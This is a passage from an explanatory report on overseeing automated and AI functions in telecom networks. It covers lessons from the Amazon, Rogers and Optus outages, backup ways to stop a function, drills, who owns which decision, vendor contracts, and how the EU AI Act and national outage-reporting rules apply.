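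Automated systems can overload one another in the same way. After Amazon's database became available again at 2:25 a.m., a system that manages physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them. There were so many attempts that many expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had reconnected to every server.

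The paused functions should resume only once the network is steady. For HR-03, that means waiting at least 15 minutes after service returns, so that its failure figure no longer includes the outage. Functions that learn from past data should also exclude the outage from their ordinary training records or keep it as a separately labelled case.

Engineers could first restart LB-07 in a few cells, then restart HR-03 once the load has settled. Energy saving should restart later because the network needs spare capacity while phones reconnect. A function that contributed to the fault should stay off until someone has corrected and tested it. Amazon, for example, put its corrected address software into one region four days after the outage began and extended it to the other regions over the next four days.

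### Access that does not depend on the failed network

Rogers's engineers used a management network to reach their routers remotely, but that network ran over the core that had failed. The operations centre had no backup connection from another provider. Many staff could not call one another because their phones also used Rogers.

Staff reached the operations centre after 2 hours and 7 minutes. Rogers sent SIM cards from other operators to remote sites almost five hours into the outage. Engineers initially had no access to the failed routers' error logs and took about 14 hours to identify the cause. The company has since built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other providers.

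Optus also had to do physical work at its sites, restarting about 100 devices in 14 places. It began rebooting equipment at 10:30 a.m., more than six hours after the outage started. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Australian government later accepted a recommendation to require operators to have remote access to their management tools when the core network fails.

Engineers can lose access to their repair tools even when every link works. Many of Amazon's repair tools relied on the enactor, the component that had broken. Engineers could have restored the service without those tools, but Howard says repairing some of them first sped up the work.

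For each automated function, the operator should list everything its off switch needs, including the management platform, the login system and the connection between them. The register lists only one off switch for LB-07, a lock in the management platform. If the data centre running that platform fails, engineers cannot use the lock. They need a second way to stop the function, such as a command at the base station that rejects changes from LB-07's account. This backup needs strong security, because an attacker could use it to stop functions or change settings.

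Another option is to make a function stop automatically if it loses contact with the platform. That suits a function that edits router configurations, but not one that routes emergency calls. It could also make hundreds of functions stop at once when one platform fails, much as Optus's routers all disconnected together. Functions that can safely hold their last settings should do so, and the operator should set the others to stop after different lengths of time without contact.

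### Drills and manual skills

iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports that Optus had rehearsed a smaller outage, in an exercise that simulated the loss of Western Australia and a possible attack on an exchange in South Australia. Rogers had also held drills, but these did not reveal that staff lacked other means of communication or that the operations centre had no backup link. Amazon's engineers had practised for a stalled address system, but with tools that relied on the enactor still working.

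In each case, the exercise left out the failure that later made recovery difficult. Xona Partners recommends that, where possible, drills go beyond "tabletop" exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. In a practical drill, the operator could disconnect engineers from the management platform and ask them to find LB-07, stop it and restore cell B's last good offset. They could do this first in a laboratory and then in a few live cells at a quiet hour. If stopping the function takes 40 minutes when the operator's safety calculation allowed for 15, the operator should improve the engineers' access or tighten the function's rate cap.

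Large drills should also include misleading information. One of Amazon's alarms pointed directly to the cause, but hundreds of others went off too, and engineers took 15 minutes to sort through them. The address records had long machine-generated names, which Howard says slowed down tired people working at night. Operators can use a recording of a past fault to test their alarms and logs on engineers who did not design them.

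Engineers also need to practise the work that automation normally does. Repairing a network with routers from two suppliers, for example, requires knowledge of both suppliers' commands. An operator could switch LB-07 to advisory mode for an hour each month and let engineers set the offsets in a few cells by hand. The engineers could compare their choices with the function's recommendations, and they would find out whether the written instructions still match the equipment. The four outages don't show how quickly such skills fade, so the operator would have to judge from the results how often to repeat the exercise.

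## Assigning responsibility inside the operator and under the law

An engineer who can reach LB-07's off switch also needs the authority to use it. Few people would object to stopping the load balancer during an outage, but on an ordinary evening, stopping it may help one team meet its target and make another team miss its own. The operator has to decide in advance who makes that choice.

### Who decides what

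| Role | Decides | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Function owner | The function's targets and settings, and when to switch it off | What this one function does |
| Outcome owner | Which target gives way when functions conflict | The service customers get in an area, whichever functions act there |
| Change authority | Whether a new function, version or permission goes live | Joint tests and staged releases |
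| Vendor | How the function works internally | Accurate information, fixes and notice of changes |
| Independent reviewer | What to examine and what to report to the board | A truthful account of how the others did their work |

The outcome owner is the role an operator is most likely to leave empty, because each function already has a team that wanted it, but an outcome such as service in cell B does not. The outcome owner also needs authority over the function owners. Otherwise, two teams with different targets have to negotiate each conflict.

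The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a similar division of responsibility for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. It separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At a network operator, the board would oversee the risks, the function and outcome owners would own them, the change authority would support and monitor the owners, and the reviewer would provide assurance. The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. At an operator, the reviewer would need access to the change log to check anything.

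### Two vendors that both kept their contracts

Suppose vendor X supplies LB-07 and promises to keep load below 80%, while vendor Y supplies HR-03 and promises to keep handover failures below 2%. Each function passed its acceptance test with the other switched off, and both vendors can show that their products work as specified, but when the functions run together they keep reversing each other's changes in cell B.

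1. The operations centre finds the reversals in the log and alerts both function owners. Each can lock their own function but not the other's.
2. The outcome owner gives handover failures priority, accepts a load of about 86%, and sets a date to review the decision.
3. The change authority records the new priority. It also finds that LB-07's current version, 4.2, has had no joint test, so it requires approval for the function's changes until that version passes one.
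4. Vendor X explains what changed in version 4.2, and both vendors hand over their logs.
5. The reviewer asks why version 4.2 went live without a joint test. That failure belongs to the operator.

These steps settle the service issue but not X's payment. Suppose X earns a bonus if load stays below 80% for 95% of the hours in a month. If the platform holds the load at 86% for three hours every evening, X meets the target in only 87.5% of hours and loses the bonus because of the operator's decision. X then has a commercial reason to resist the platform's decisions. The contract should exclude from the bonus calculation any hours in which the platform overruled LB-07 and LB-07 complied.

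The contract should also limit how much LB-07 may worsen other functions' results, for example by requiring it to keep handover failures below 2% in the cells it changes. X can fairly object that it has no copy of its competitor's product to test against. The operator could therefore run the joint test and hold X liable only for the combinations and versions tested. Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, proposes a similar division of work, in which suppliers would document the interactions they know about and state what they have not tested, while the companies that see the real setting would do most of the testing there.

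Some disputes about which function caused a fault will remain. Riggio's software makes too many errors to be the basis for deciding who pays when several functions act in the same cells. A contract could split the cost of an investigation equally until better evidence, such as a trial that pauses one function, shows the cause.

### Which network functions the EU AI Act covers

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, "high-risk" systems carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. One high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks.

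The AI Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a *provider* as a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. An operator that builds an agent for its own network, as Deutsche Telekom did with RAN Guardian, can be both. If a system is high-risk, the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

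Most automated functions in a network probably fall outside the category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit it to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, and only where a member state has formally identified the operator as a critical entity. The table applies the draft to some typical functions. The last two rows are inferences from the draft's wording.

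| AI function | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud data centre | Yes, at a critical entity | It directly prevents physical harm |
| Network optimisation or load prediction | No | It improves service and has no direct safety function |
| Handling of fault tickets | No | It supports operations |
| Detection of intruders on the network | No | It serves cybersecurity only |
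| Detection of overheating batteries at a core site | Probably, at a critical entity | It detects a danger to people and property |
| Agent that reroutes traffic, including emergency calls | Unclear | Its failure could endanger people, but it does not protect equipment |

The last row depends on a disagreement between two texts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. But it also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that this kind of test can cover systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

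An agent that can cut a region off from emergency calls fits that description. The opposing argument is that the category covers systems *intended* as safety components, and that the draft guidelines use direct physical protection as a criterion. The draft is not binding and dates from May, before the amendment. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Until a final text or a court ruling settles the point, an operator would be prudent to treat such an agent as high-risk.

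Operators have time to prepare, because the amendment postponed the duties for this category to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as some radio equipment, to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared that month and that the rest are unfinished.

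Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption gives operators a reason to keep old functions running, and possibly to put off a redesign that would make them safer.

The amendment also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Operators could include similar terms in contracts for functions such as LB-07, which the law probably doesn't cover.

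### Whether the AI Act reaches interaction

The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse does include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Nugteren points to Article 72(2), which requires providers to analyse such interactions once a system is in use. But each provider analyses only its own system's interactions, and the Act has no procedure for combining the findings. Even if LB-07 and HR-03 were both high-risk, X and Y would each have only half the evidence.

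Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would also assess several linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so a company could not escape the rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. RAN Guardian's agents, which work in sequence, could fall under this rule if their purpose were high-risk. Nugteren notes that the rule does not cover agents under separate control that harm each other's work but serve no common high-risk purpose. Two vendors' functions in one cell are in this position.

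Incident reporting has a similar limit. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on this article assumes a single system causes each incident. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to one another without any agreement. If two vendors' products are involved in a network fault and each vendor considers the other's product the more likely cause, both may fail to report it.

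The definition of a serious incident is narrow, too. It covers "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and engineers reverse most network outages within a day. A death that followed from a failed emergency call could still qualify, because indirect harm counts. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance says that incidents in sectors with their own equivalent reporting rules would be reportable under the AI Act only if they infringe fundamental rights. Operators would therefore report most network failures under network security law.

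*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It recommends that providers begin with a complete inventory of an agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, which is close to what an operator's register would contain.

### Duties to keep the network running

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022, which member states apply through national legislation, covers public communications networks of every size. It requires an operator's management to approve and oversee measures against risks to its systems, including attacks and accidental failures. After a significant incident, the operator has to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. This duty covers significant outages whether they result from an attack,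 a cut cable or two control loops interfering with each other.

The United Kingdom's Communications Act, as amended in 2021, is broader still. Its definition of a security compromise includes anything that compromises a network's "availability, performance or functionality". Because this covers performance, a conflict that leaves cells congested could count even if no service fails. Operators must identify and reduce the risk of security compromises, prepare for them, and report significant ones to the regulator, Ofcom. Regulations from 2022 also require someone at board level to take responsibility for supervising this work.

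The United States, Canada and Australia require operators to report large outages. Under Part 4 of the FCC's rules, a mobile operator must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes. It must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage and file a final report, including the root cause, within 30 days. An outage that cut off 40,000 users would qualify after 30 minutes, while an outage at a single cell with 400 users would take more than 37 hours to qualify on user-minutes alone.

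After the Rogers outage, Canada's regulator, the CRTC, ordered carriers in 2023 to report major outages within two hours and to explain the causes in a fuller report within 14 days. Australia's 2024 standard on outage communications, which followed the Optus failure, requires carriers to keep customers informed. It defines a major outage as one that affects at least 100,000 services, or every service in a state or territory, for more than an hour. Since November 2025, carriers have also had to give the regulator and emergency services real-time information about outages.

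| Rules | What the duty attaches to | A harmful conflict between two functions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Each high-risk AI system, its provider and its deployer | Each provider analyses its own system's interactions |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Each digital product and its maker | Outside, unless it involves a security weakness |
| NIS2 | The operator and the security of its services | Inside; reportable if significant |
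| UK Communications Act | The operator and its network's availability, performance and functionality | Inside; the operator has to reduce the risk beforehand |
| US, Canadian and Australian outage rules | The operator and the size of the outage | Reportable above a threshold |

The Cyber Resilience Act, in the second row, applies to vendors. Its duties to report and patch security weaknesses began in September 2026, and its other duties begin in December 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*.

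The rules that best cover interaction are therefore general ones that do not mention AI, such as a duty to keep the network available. An operator cannot escape that duty by showing that every function worked correctly. These rules also apply to fixed scripts, which generally fall outside the AI Act because they infer nothing from their inputs. However, none expressly requires an operator to list its automated functions, test them together or name the person who settles their conflicts. Conflicts that slow a few hundred cells for months may never reach a reporting threshold. The FCC also keeps outage reports confidential by default, so when one operator discovers that two functions are dangerous together, the next operator to install both may not find out.

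### Voluntary schemes and who checks them

TM Forum's 2026 work on agents comes closest to filling this gap. Pearce reports that the association wants to turn trust in agents into proof. It calls for limiting agents' authority and verifying their actions, but operators can choose whether to follow this advice. Its validation service covers autonomy levels, and a Level 4 certificate does not establish that an agent stayed within its permissions. An auditor could test that by comparing a random sample of 200 logged changes with the agent's permissions at the time of each change.

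Telecompaper's *NGMN outlines agentic AI roadmap towards Level 4 autonomy in mobile networks* describes NGMN's August paper as a reference framework for selecting network components, with a comparison of open-source software and standards. An operator can use this guidance to write a tender, but it does not set a pass mark or provide for inspection.

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, published a Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap in 2024, and 19 operators committed to it at the launch. Companies use it to rate themselves on their values and strategy, how they organise responsibility for AI, their technical controls, their dealings with suppliers and their communication with staff. The questions about responsibility and suppliers are useful for assigning the five roles. But because an operator rates itself, and the rating covers all its uses of AI, from customer service to marketing,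 a good rating is weak evidence of how well it oversees two functions interacting in a cell.

### Outside review and the speed of repairs

Supporters of stricter rules argue that an operator's mistakes harm people who had no part in its decisions, such as someone who cannot call an ambulance. Insiders can also miss failures in their own checks. The flaw in Rogers's risk ratings, for example, became public through an outside assessment for the regulator. Nugteren describes a proposed "Risk Jump", under which a highly autonomous system would be classed as high-risk in any field. She would also consider whether an agent can start actions unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. Those criteria would cover an agent that edits routers, but not two simple load balancers that destabilise each other.

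Opponents reply that an approval duty would delay repairs as well as mistakes. The harm from that delay depends heavily on which repairs need approval. Suppose, for illustration, that approval adds 30 minutes to each of 5,000 ordinary repairs a year, and that each repair affects 10,000 customers. The delay would add 1.5 billion customer-minutes of disruption a year. A 14-hour outage for 10 million customers amounts to 8.4 billion customer-minutes, so approval would have to prevent one such outage about every five and a half years to offset the delay.

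Suppose that only 50 repairs a year need approval, each on equipment serving 200,000 customers. The delays would total 300 million customer-minutes a year, and preventing one such outage every 28 years would justify them. The case for requiring approval for every repair is weak, especially since ordinary repairs seldom put a whole network at risk, but it is much stronger for the few repairs with a very wide reach. An operator would still need an exception for emergencies, with a review afterwards.

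A regulator or an independent auditor could review the automated functions once a year without having to approve repairs. The reviewer could check the register against the change log, read the results of joint tests, watch engineers stop a function without using the main network, and ask who owns the service in cell B. These checks would not delay repairs, and they would cover both fixed scripts and AI agents.
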